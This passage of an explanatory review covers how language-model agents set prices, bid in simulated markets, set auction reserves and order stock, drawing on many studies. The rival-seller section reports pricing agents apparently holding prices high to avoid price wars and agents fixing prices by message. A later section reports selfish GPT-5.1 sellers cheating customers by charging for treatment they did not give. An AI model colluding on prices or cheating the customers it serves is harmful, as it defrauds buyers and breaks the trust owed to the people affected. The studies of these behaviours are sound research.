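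Trying nearby prices is a sensible way to find a fixed optimum, but when demand changes over time, results from earlier trials become outdated. An agent that compares profit at $6 in one period with profit at $7 in another may mistake the effect of changing demand for the effect of the price. To separate the two, the agent needs an explicit model of how demand changes over time, and Gemini 3 Pro's notes suggest that it had one. A model's notes do not always reflect its reasoning accurately, but here the prices support the same interpretation. The comparison was not quite even because both models ran at their default settings, with high reasoning effort for Gemini 3 Pro and medium for GPT-5.

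### Bidding for customers with hidden tastes

Bazaar, the simulated market that Ahmed and colleagues built at Visa Research, adds difficulty by requiring the agent to choose the product as well as the price and by changing demand without warning or a regular pattern.

In each round, the agent makes a separate sealed offer to each of 24 customers, naming a product and a whole-dollar price. The product has three features, labelled A, B and C, with five quality levels each, so there are 125 possible versions. Ahmed and colleagues left the features abstract to stop models from relying on what they know about real goods such as phones or televisions.

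Three rule-based rivals bid at the same time. Each can produce one feature cheaply and always offers the same product, with the top level of that feature and the lowest level of the other two. For each customer, a rival starts at $3 above its cost, raises its price by 50 cents to $1.50 after a win, and lowers it by 25 to 75 cents after a loss, but never charges less than $1 above cost. The customer accepts the offer with the greatest value minus price.

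All the sellers see the winning product and its price, and the winner learns its own profit. Nobody sees the losing offers. The agent writes down what it now believes about the customer, and after all 24 auctions it updates an overall strategy. A run lasts nearly 80 rounds.

In an example based on the benchmark's typical costs and tastes, a customer cares a lot about features A and B but little about C. The agent's best product for this customer costs $79.75 to make and is worth $10 more to the customer than the best rival product. If that rival charges $77.80, the agent wins at any price below $87.80 and could earn up to $8.05. At $82 it wins the sale but earns only $2.25, which is $5.80 less than it could have earned. At $89 it loses the sale and the entire $8.05. Ahmed and colleagues divide each agent's regret into underpricing on the sales it won and profit missed on the sales it lost.

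When the agent wins a sale at $82, it can't tell that $87 would also have worked, because it never sees the rival's losing offer. It does see when it loses a sale, so an agent that reacts only to visible failures will tend to cut prices after losses and leave them unchanged after wins, even if it has no built-in preference for low prices. The agent can correct this by raising its price until it loses a sale. It gives up that one sale but earns more in every later round.

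The possible profit also depends on how the agent plays, because each time it wins a customer, its rivals lower their prices for that customer. Once the rival in the example reaches its minimum margin, the most the agent can charge falls from $87.80 to $85.80. Two agents in the same market can therefore have different possible profits, and each agent's efficiency is measured against its own.

### Underpriced wins and lost sales

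The table gives averages over ten runs, or three for GPT-5.5. Some models ran with raised reasoning effort, which changes the results a great deal.

| Model | Profit | Auctions won | Efficiency | Missed through underpricing | Missed through lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | 0.32 | $3,628 | $2,678 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | $2,693 | 77.4% | 0.31 | $4,476 | $1,450 |
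| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | $2,614 | 77.9% | 0.31 | $4,264 | $1,565 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | 0.23 | $5,058 | $1,570 |
| GPT-5.3, default | $1,536 | 66.4% | 0.16 | $4,812 | $3,107 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | $1,001 | 55.1% | 0.10 | $3,945 | $5,197 |
| GPT-5.4, default | $266 | 36.2% | 0.03 | $3,054 | $7,703 |

The most successful agents mainly erred by charging too little. Underpricing accounted for 58% of the profit that Opus 4.6 missed and about three-quarters of what GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed. In the full ranking, each of the eleven most efficient entries lost more profit to underpricing than to missed sales. The weakest agents instead failed to win customers they could have served at a profit.

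Opus 4.6 earned an average of $2.39 per sale and could have earned about $2.90 more. This gap includes more than pricing errors, because the ideal merchant in the calculation also chooses the most profitable product, while the agent sometimes made a sale with a less profitable one. The ideal merchant can also charge cents, whereas the agent was instructed to bid in whole dollars. Rounding down to a whole dollar costs about 50 cents on an average sale, so this instruction probably explains a noticeable part of the gap.

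A smaller test, with three runs per model, suggests that they can't explain most of it. Ahmed and colleagues built a market in which the agent could make every customer a better product than any rival could, so it only had to decide how much to charge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 earned more than $6 per sale. GPT-5.4 at high effort won 71% of the auctions but earned only $2.50 on each, and its total profit was about a third of theirs.

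Some agents bid exactly cost for the most basic product, which earns nothing even if the bid wins. Opus 4.7 made 1,756 such bids over its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 934. In 59% of Sonnet's cases, it explicitly wrote that it was giving up on the customer. Other models used these bids as experiments, since they reveal the winning offer, which might be informative. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never bid this way.

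For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, a simple, standard method for bandit problems, in which a player must learn which of several options works best by trying them. The program uses no language model and starts with no knowledge of the market. For each customer, it keeps a tally of wins and losses for every feature level and for six possible margins between $1 and $12. In each round, it draws a plausible success rate for each option from these tallies, picks the options with the highest draws, and adds the result to the tallies.

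This program earned $1,426, more than six of the eleven language models at their basic settings, even though its updates count wins and ignore profit. It therefore favors a $1 margin over a $4 margin that wins half as often, although the $4 margin earns twice as much. As expected, it made only $1.17 per sale. A version that learned from profit would be a stronger and fairer baseline.

Newer models did not reliably earn more than older ones. At default settings, Opus 4.7 earned about a third as much as Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both earned less than GPT-5.3. More reasoning effort narrowed or reversed some of these gaps. The newest models in the study are Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

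### After customers change their minds

Between rounds 31 and 40, half of Bazaar's customers swap their tastes for two of the features. For example, a customer who cared a lot about A and little about B now does the reverse. They don't all switch in the same round, and the agent isn't told. The other 12 customers stay the same, so an agent that started learning from scratch would throw away knowledge that was still accurate.

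For the customers who changed, Ahmed and colleagues measured recovery by comparing each agent's win rate in the last ten rounds with its peak win rate before the change.

| Model | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −19.2 |

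GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 learned fastest at the start, with win rates rising by 46 and 40 points over the first 30 rounds, but then recovered worst. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that strong beliefs are hard to revise. That is plausible, but two models are weak evidence for a general trade-off between learning and adapting. Win rates also leave out part of the damage, because an agent can win customers back by cutting its margin.

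The agents' notes show that they usually noticed the losses within a few rounds but drew the wrong conclusions from them. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 had won a customer in 30 of 34 rounds with a product priced at $85. When the customer's tastes changed and the offer lost, the model described the loss as "a significant anomaly" and cut the price by $1. After five losses, it decided, incorrectly, that its rivals had lower basic costs. It then went back to the old product at the lowest price it could afford, but still lost that customer in all 35 rounds after the change in taste.

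Sonnet 4.6 had treated a change in the customer's taste as a pricing problem. The customer no longer wanted the product, so no price above cost would have saved the sale. A shop owner who saw only the falling price might well have concluded that there was a price war.

GPT-5.3 failed differently with another customer. It kept experimenting after the change, but only with products that were strong in one feature, where the specialist rivals had the advantage. The best product combined good levels of two features with a little of the third. GPT-5.3 did not try it in any of the five runs that Ahmed and colleagues examined.

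Gemini 3.1 Pro kept short notes, which by round 30 were mostly about the customers it was still losing and what to try on them next. Opus 4.6 kept a long list of products and prices under a heading in which it told itself to change nothing. Such a list is useful while demand is stable, and Opus 4.6 earned the most overall. But its instructions to itself stayed in the prompt and could discourage the experiments it needed once demand had changed.

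Thompson sampling needed about 30 rounds to regain its earlier win rate, while the best language models needed 5 to 10. Speed of adaptation may therefore be the main advantage of language models over simple pricing software, though only some of them adapted quickly.

### Reserve prices

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is greater. If nobody bids as much as the reserve, the item stays unsold. The seller has to pick the reserve before seeing any bids. Under standard assumptions, the seller should not raise it because more bidders turn up, although many people's intuition is to do so.

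To see why, let F(r) be the chance that a bidder values the item at less than the reserve r, and let f(r) be the density of bidders' values at r. Assume that the item is worth nothing to the seller if it stays unsold. A slightly higher reserve helps when exactly one bidder is above it, because that bidder then pays a little more. It hurts when the highest bidder is right at the reserve, because the seller then loses the sale and its price, r. With n bidders, the net gain per dollar of increase is

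n × F(r)^(n−1) × [1 − F(r) − r × f(r)]

The number of bidders appears only outside the square brackets, in a factor that is always positive, so it changes the size of the gain but not its sign. The best reserve is therefore the one that makes the bracket zero, however many bidders there are. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) proves that this remains true when the seller doesn't know how many bidders will come. With a single bidder, the reserve works like a posted price, and the best reserve is the monopoly price.

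In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave this task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model played 40 sellers for 60 rounds, with 1, 4, 7 or 10 simulated bidders per round, and tried to maximize profit. In one version most bidders had low values, with F(v) = (v/100)^(1/3). The bracket is then zero where F equals three-quarters, so the best reserve was 100 × (3/4)³, or about $42. In the other version most bidders had high values, and the best reserve was $63.

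The models raised their reserves when the number of bidders went from one to four, then levelled off at around $20 to $26. People in the original experiment raised theirs further, to nearly $40. The models' average reserves, $16 to $23, were again well below the best reserve in either version. The models still earned slightly higher average profits than people, at $33.00 to $34.54 per round compared with $32.83.

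A low reserve can do so little harm because competition between bidders usually sets the price. The table compares a reserve of $20 with the best reserve in the version where most values are low.

| Bidders | Expected revenue, $20 reserve | Expected revenue, $42 reserve | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.30 | $10.55 | 21% |
| 4 | $31.22 | $33.66 | 7% |
| 7 | $47.22 | $48.42 | 2.5% |
| 10 | $57.80 | $58.30 | 0.9% |

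The models set the reserve price lowest when there is only one bidder, which is when it matters most. A seller who judged the models by average profit would hardly notice this error, because auctions with many bidders bring in most of the money.

The error was also very consistent. Feng and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found correlations above 0.99 between the runs. Changing how randomly the models chose words made little difference, so averaging several answers would not have helped. However, each model had to play a person with a given age, gender and field of study, so it may partly have been imitating how people price instead of looking for the best reserve. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

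A seller can be right to raise the reserve when there are more bidders. *Never Say Never* (2022) shows that the best reserve can vary with the number of bidders if they are loss-averse, meaning they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Feng and colleagues drew their bidders' values from a fixed formula, so their sellers didn't have this reason to raise it.

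## Selling against rivals: telling a mistake from a strategy

A seller with a rival can profit from pricing well above the competitive level, because a price cut may lead the rival to cut its own price in response. When two pricing agents both set prices this high, they may be misjudging their market, or they may be deliberately avoiding a price war.

### Price, profit and a forced cut

Several of the two-seller studies add a rival to the market in which GPT-4 sold alone, where each unit costs $1. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r then sells

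100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

units per period. The competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Researchers often report a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Price both sellers charge | Price index | Units each sells | Profit each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 0 | 47.1 | $22.30 |
| $1.70 | 0.50 | 43.5 | $30.40 |
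| $1.93 (monopoly) | 1 | 36.5 | $33.75 |
| $2.00 | 1.17 | 33.3 | $33.30 |
| $2.20 | 1.61 | 23.7 | $28.40 |
| $2.35 | 1.94 | 16.5 | $22.30 |
| $2.50 | 2.27 | 10.7 | $16.00 |

Sometimes the price alone shows whether a seller has made a mistake. Whatever its rival charges, a seller can't gain in a single period by charging more than $1.80, the best price for a shop with no rival. If both sellers charge between $1.80 and $1.93, restraint could explain it. If both charge more than $1.93, neither competition nor restraint can explain it, because both would earn more at lower prices. Prices below $1.47 are also a mistake, since either seller could gain by raising its price alone.

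Comparing profits can help tell a mistake from a strategy in a few more cases. Two sellers that both charge more than $2.35 earn less than they would by competing. But if both charge between $1.47 and $2.35, they earn more than they would by competing, even if they chose those prices by accident, so a high profit doesn't prove that an agent had a good reason for its price.

The remaining cases depend on how the rival responds to a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge $1.93 and one drops to $1.66, its most profitable price for that period. It earns about $41.20 instead of $33.75. If the rival ignores the cut, the seller gains $7.40 and should have cut earlier. If the cut leads both to charge the competitive price for just one period, the seller loses $11.50 in that period and would have earned more by staying at $1.93.

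Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this experimentally. They copy a running market, including both agents' histories and notes and the random seeds for their future answers. In one copy they force a seller to cut its price for a single period, then compare the rival's next price in the two copies. A rival with no strategy beyond maximizing its current profit will still lower its price by roughly 30 to 45 cents for each dollar of the cut, so they look for a larger response than that, and for a cut that is unprofitable for the seller that made it.

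### GPT-4 under two wordings

In the main experiment of Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents competed in this market for 300 periods. They could communicate only through their prices, unlike agents in a vending simulation that used messages to fix prices. Both agents received the usual instruction to maximize long-run profit, followed by one of two additions. One was an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other was permission to try risky experiments, with a note that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each wording.

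Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. With the second wording, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, and each seller earned about $28.60. The first wording led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. Pricing slightly above the monopoly level reduces profits very little. If both sellers charge $2.00, each earns about 1% less than at the monopoly price of $1.93.

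The agents did not learn anything new about demand from the second wording. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents answered yes in all 20 samples with each wording. An agent this sensitive to wording could still be calculating, because many different price levels can be stable when sellers react to each other. The wording might only have tipped the agents towards one of them.

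An experiment on the agents' notes provides better evidence of deliberate restraint. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early periods, erased an agent's notes and inserted a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 4 cents on average, whereas a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 4 cents. Both tests erased the old notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions. The agents also noted concerns about price wars unprompted, but in only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in their plans.

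Fish and colleagues also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they read as consistent with reward and punishment. This evidence is weaker, because a seller that simply maximized its current profit against the rival's last price would follow that price more closely than the agent did. With the first wording, the agent's next price fell by about 10 cents for each dollar the rival's price fell, or about 20 cents once the effects in later periods are included. Tran and Yu found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, even when they told it that only the current period counted.

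Another test points towards habit. If agents keep prices high to protect future profit, they should cut prices when they care less about the future. Fish and colleagues added an instruction that profit is always better sooner than later, and the average price hardly changed, from $1.689 to $1.685. The instruction didn't specify how much better, so a patient agent could still have had reason to keep prices high. But agents given the instruction mentioned price wars more often in their plans, which suggests that talk of the future had an unintended effect.

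GPT-4 had already found the best price in a market without rivals, so an inability to search for a good price probably doesn't explain why it held back from cutting its price against rivals. But neither study forced a GPT-4 agent to cut its price, so it remains unclear whether doing so would have been more profitable.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also found that the wording affected prices. With the first wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price fell below the competitive level. Changing a few words thus moved the model from mostly overpricing to mostly underpricing, at least by the standard of a single round.

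### Qwen3-8B: high prices and low profits

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is a much clearer case of error. Tran and Yu ran it against a copy of itself for 40 sessions of 100 periods. Its average price index was 1.86, or about $2.31. It earned 0.89 times the competitive profit, whereas two sellers at the monopoly price would each earn 1.51 times the competitive profit. The margin of error is 0.14, so Qwen3-8B's profit may not be below the competitive level, but it is far below the monopoly level.

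When Tran and Yu forced one seller to make its most profitable price cut, the rival lowered its own price by only 9 cents for each dollar of the cut. Over six periods, the first seller gained 3.83 times the competitive profit for one period. No single period in this market can yield more than about 2.5 times that profit, so the seller most likely stayed at a lower price after seeing how much the forced cut earned. If so, the agent was able to use the lower price but had not tried it enough.

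Two further checks also point to a mistake rather than a strategy. When told that only the current period counted, Qwen3-8B charged no less, with an index of 2.16 and a profit 0.81 times the competitive one, so concern for the future can't have kept its prices up. Tran and Yu also multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, which changes only the currency unit. The index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, meaning that the agent charged about $2.31 when a unit cost $1 but about $19.20 when it cost $10. They class this as anchoring on the currency.

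An average price can also be misleading, as it was in the run in the larger currency. The index of 0.98 was close to monopoly pricing, but the sellers earned only 0.95 times the competitive profit. Prices must have varied widely around that average, far too high for some sellers or sessions and too low for others.

The table gives Tran and Yu's results for several open models. The last column shows how much the rival cuts its price for each dollar of a forced cut. Without any strategy, 30 to 45 cents would be normal.

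| Model | Price index | Index with prices ×10 | Profit relative to competitive | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.81 | $0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.31 | $0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 1.18 | $0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.20 | $0.02 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.78 | $0.01 |

Phi-4 and Mistral-7B would pass a test based only on price and profit, because they charged well above the competitive price and earned about 20% more than the competitive profit. But their rivals hardly responded to a price cut, and for Mistral-7B the most profitable cut clearly raised the seller's profit. Each Mistral-7B seller was making a mistake that happened to benefit the other. If one seller's owner fixed the mistake, that owner would earn more and the rival less, at least until the rival noticed.

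Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B a great deal, lowering the price index to 0.50 and raising profit to 1.31 times the competitive level. With reasoning, the model showed no sign of punishment, but about 15% of its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, compared with 1% without reasoning. Such talk is therefore poor evidence of what an agent will do.

### GPT-5.2 and the same price for different reasons

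Tran and Yu gave GPT-5.2 the instructions and note files used by Fish and colleagues, then forced a 10% cut in its rival's price. GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by $1.01 for each dollar of the rival's cut, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have lowered it by 37 cents. It did not match the cut when told that only the current period counted. This is the best evidence in either study that an untrained pricing agent was following a strategy.

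The strategy was not very profitable. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Only two of the eight sessions settled at high prices that were profitable for both sellers. Of the other six, one settled above the monopoly price, one had unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and two had prices that were still falling after 100 periods. The model can evidently have a sensible policy towards its rival and still fail to find a good price.

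Fish and colleagues' own rerun with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 is consistent with that. Over 21 runs using the first wording, the average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, whereas two sellers who both charged $1.79 would earn about $32.50 each. The median run had a lower price ($1.72) but a higher profit ($29.19), which suggests that a few runs with very high prices lowered the average profit.

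The need for a forced cut is clearest in agents that Tran and Yu trained themselves. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more. Some agents trained against a rival that always copied their last price, and others against one that often undercut them. When paired with copies of themselves, both types usually settled at $2.00, exactly twice their cost. Choosing a round number lost them little profit, and they earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

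The agents trained against a copying rival did not respond when a rival cut its price by 10%, so the cut would have been profitable for the rival. These agents had learned to avoid provoking a reaction that their new rival would never have. The agents trained against an undercutting rival matched the cut in full, though this made the cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Nothing in the ordinary record of prices and profits distinguished the two types of agent.

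Tran and Yu's test forces a price cut for one period, so it would miss an agent that reacts only when a rival keeps its price low. Apart from GPT-5.2, they tested pricing only on open models, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### What the agent can see

Bichler and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the software around it. Their standard design followed Fish and colleagues and showed each agent the full history and the rival's prices. Two such agents in the market above charged about the monopoly price. Asking the agents for a probability for each price on a list, instead of a single price, made almost no difference.

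The information mattered much more. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary of the results at each price. Doing both lowered it further. Adding a list of probabilities and a decision only every 50 periods brought the index down to 0.13, close to the competitive level. Each design had five runs, and Bichler and colleagues caution that individual runs varied widely.

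This looks more like strategy than a general inability to price. An agent that was just bad at finding the best price should not move close to the competitive price when given less information. The agents' notes also changed with the information they received. With the full history and visible rival prices, 96–99% of notes discussed the rival. With summaries and hidden prices, only 3–6% did, and the notes were mostly about which of the agent's own prices had sold well. But Bichler and colleagues did not force price cuts, and they point out that a seller in a stable high-price market might still gain by cutting its price.

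Whether restraint pays also depends on the rival. Bichler and colleagues built a second market in which the goods are identical, each unit costs the seller 0.10, and the cheaper seller gets all 1,000 customers as long as it charges no more than 0.36. One rival was a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. From the third period on, the Gemini agent matched the program's price. A tie counted as a sale for both, so their prices rose together and reached 0.36 in period 21.

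The agent's high prices were a costly mistake against a learning program called coin betting. The program set its prices slightly lower and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 periods.

A third case is harder to classify. A Gemini agent held its price at 0.36 for the last 100 periods against another Gemini agent that matched it two-thirds of the time and undercut it slightly in the rest. The undercutter took 66% of the profit. The first agent may have been overpricing, since it could perhaps have earned more by responding, but it still made about 87 per period, compared with at most 13 each if both had charged a competitive price. Each of these three examples is a single run, so they don't show how common such outcomes are.

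### Sellers who know more than their customers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market where overpricing drives customers away altogether. Four GPT-5.1 sellers served four GPT-5.1 customers. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, and an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed away received $1.60.

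Without any rules, a selfish seller does best by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. A customer who expects this has a 50% chance of receiving $10 and always pays the higher price, so the expected payoff is $5 minus that price. In theory, competition pushes the higher price down to $3, leaving the customer with $2 and the seller with $1.

GPT-5.1 sellers told to maximize their own payoff charged $7 on average for the expensive treatment, and those given no objective charged $8. The customers' expected payoffs were therefore −$2 and −$3. None of them bought, so the sellers earned nothing. Restraint towards rivals can't explain these prices, since even a monopolist would have needed to charge less to attract anyone.

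The sellers corrected part of this error when the market ran for 16 rounds. Lost customers are easy to notice, and prices fell quickly. From round 4 on, almost all customers bought. The higher price then stayed around $4 to $6, still above the theoretical $3, and selfish sellers kept cheating almost every time.

The sellers' prices departed from theory at the start and at the end. The first departure was a mistake that cost them money, but the high price at the end was not. When customers could recognize individual sellers, the four selfish sellers earned about $100 in total over the 16 rounds, whereas the theory predicts $64. The customers received about $55, but would have had $102 if they had all stayed at home. They bought once prices looked low enough and gave little weight to the sellers' incentive to cheat.

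The theoretical benchmark looked like a doubtful guide to good pricing in another version of the market, where sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. In single-round markets, the selfish sellers charged $5 and $9 on average, so they earned the same $3 margin on both treatments and had no reason to cheat. That offer was worth $3 to a customer, well above the $1.60 for staying away, but nobody accepted it. Sellers with no stated objective charged $4 and $7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable for them. A customer who foresaw this would have valued the offer at only $1, less than staying away, yet every customer bought.

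## Ordering stock and buying for a user

After setting a price, a shop has to decide how many units to order, usually before it knows how many it will sell. Economists call the simplest version of this decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning and can't return unsold copies.

### The best order

Suppose a unit sells for 12 francs and costs 3, leftover units are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Ordering one unit too few costs the seller the 9 francs it would have earned, and ordering one too many costs it 3 francs.

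A 200th unit sells only if demand is at least 200, which happens 101 times in 300. It therefore brings in 4.04 francs on average, more than it costs, so the seller should order it. A 227th unit would bring in only 2.96 francs. The best order is about 225, and demand will be no higher than that three-quarters of the time. In general, the best order q* satisfies

chance that demand is at most q* = S / (S + L)

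where S is the cost of running one unit short and L is the cost of having one left over. Here the ratio is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. If a unit costs 9 francs instead of 3, the ratio falls to 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25 and the best order falls to 75.

An order of 150, about the average demand, is 75 units off the best order in both cases and reduces profit by a little over 110 francs. That is 11% of the best possible profit of 1,017 francs when the unit is cheap, but nearly all of the best possible profit of 114 francs when it is expensive.

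### Orders that ignore the cost

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each model placed 15 orders at each unit cost and learned the actual demand and its profit after every round. The human figures in the table come from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000. The profit columns show the expected profit from placing the average order every time.

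| | Average order, unit cost 3 | Expected profit | Average order, unit cost 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 980 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −60 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 896 | 158 | −24 |

People and models all ordered too little of the cheap unit and too much of the expensive one. Liu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4's excess order of the expensive unit was 70% larger than people's. But GPT-4 came slightly closer than people did to the best order for the cheap unit.

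The models' main error was hardly adjusting their orders to the unit's cost. When a unit becomes more expensive, the order should fall by 150 units. People cut theirs by 43, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by 7, and Llama raised its order by 11. Anchoring on average demand, which Liu and colleagues give as the main explanation, can't fully explain the errors. An agent that started from the average of 150 and adjusted too little would order between 75 and 150 of the expensive unit, but all three models ordered more than 150.

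*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the human experiment with six models playing the participants. GPT-4 ordered 184 and 171 units, close to its figures in the table. The most responsive model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, reduced its order by only 26 units.

An agent with this fault can look competent when the best order is near the average. Liu and colleagues also tested lopsided demand, where the best orders were 165 for the cheap unit and 135 for the expensive one. GPT-4 again barely responded to the cost, ordering 168 and 164, but its order for the cheap unit was almost perfect. GPT-4o did respond to the cost in this test, ordering 166 and 139.

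### Giving the model the formula

Liu and colleagues report a "paradox of intelligence", in which reasoning led the more sophisticated GPT-4 to worse orders than the more efficient GPT-4o. The difference appeared when the prompt included the formula for the best order, as in one test where demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. Without the formula, the two models made similar errors when demand was evenly spread.

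| | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 3 | 1,125 | 1,112 | 1,126 | 1,002 |
| Unit cost 9 | 975 | 980 | 976 | 1,001 |

GPT-4o followed the formula almost exactly. GPT-4 was slightly off, but its larger error cost only about 3 francs out of an expected profit of more than 9,000. The original demand range provides stronger evidence that GPT-4 had trouble with the formula, because its error in ordering the expensive unit grew by about 1.2 units per round.

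Liu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. In their example, GPT-4 wrote that the formula gave 225 units, then ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. They say this example comes from the condition with the expensive unit, where the formula actually gives 75. If so, GPT-4's main mistake was applying the formula wrongly, and lowering the order to 210 brought it slightly closer to the best order.

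The paradox also depends on treating GPT-4 as the more capable model. GPT-4o came out a year later, so the results could equally show that the newer model follows instructions better. Both models are now very old, and neither reasons at length before answering, as later models do. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025), the early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini used the exact solution to a newsvendor problem to guide their search for the best order quantity, while GPT-4o failed to produce a reasonable answer.

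### AIM-Bench and newer tests

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models on the newsvendor problem and on longer inventory tasks. They measured the pull towards average demand with a number α, defined by

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An α of 0 means the agent places the best order, and an α of 1 means it orders the average. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, which would mean ordering 195 of the cheap units in the example above. GPT-4o scored close to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost 1.4, so it adjusted from the average in the wrong direction. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, showed no bias toward the average.

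Prompting Qwen 2.5 to think more slowly and reflectively lowered its α from 0.70 to about 0.26. When demand is evenly spread, lost profit is proportional to the square of α, so this change would remove 87% of the loss.

Zhao and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about demand chasing, the habit of moving an order towards the latest demand even when demand is random from round to round. Liu and colleagues found that, after the orders that missed demand by the most, GPT-4 moved its next order towards the latest demand 86–93% of the time and GPT-4o 83–100%. People did so only 17–38% of the time and usually left their order unchanged.

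That count slightly overstates demand chasing. An unusually high order is more likely than a typical one to exceed that round's demand, and the order after it is likely to be lower even without chasing. An agent whose orders varied at random with a spread of 20 units would therefore move towards demand about 55% of the time. This effect is too small to explain the models' rates.

Zhao and colleagues instead measured the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, and found less demand chasing than in people. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different prompts and measures. Counting only the direction of each order change gives a one-unit change the same weight as a 100-unit change.

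Models that ordered well in the newsvendor task could still order badly in a longer one, the beer game. In this game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up the chain, and deliveries take time. Small changes in customer demand can grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, known as the bullwhip effect. All five models produced it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the worst, with variability growing 19-fold or more between neighbouring firms. Letting each agent see information about its partners cut Qwen's growth in variability from about 14-fold and 23-fold to 4-fold and 11-fold. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) adds that agents can themselves introduce variation, because their orders may differ between runs even when demand and stock are the same.

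A shop that tracks only how often it runs out of stock could miss overordering. When stock carried over from one period to the next, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 both ran out in about a quarter of periods. But Qwen held nearly three times as much stock, and its costs were almost twice as high.

Feng and colleagues, who found that models set reserve prices far too low, did not find a pull towards average demand when they gave models a newsvendor task. The models' orders clustered near the best quantity and varied much less than people's.

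Tests on newer models mostly use harder tasks. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares agents that choose every order themselves with agents that first see the recommendation of a standard ordering rule. *SabreAgent* (2026) gives scores for three models in both arrangements. Choosing alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.49 overall, and GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored 0.46. All three scored above 0.8 in their best setting and below 0.25 in their worst. Seeing the recommendation raised Gemini's overall score to 0.54 and Grok's to 0.51 but barely changed GPT-5 Mini's.

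These models are small and cheap, and an overall score doesn't distinguish ordering too close to average demand from other mistakes. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest current models still make the newsvendor error.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

When an agent shops for a user, a website may preselect one option, recommend another or make some facts easier to find. These features are called nudges if they steer a choice without removing any option. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people in a game designed to measure the effect of nudges.

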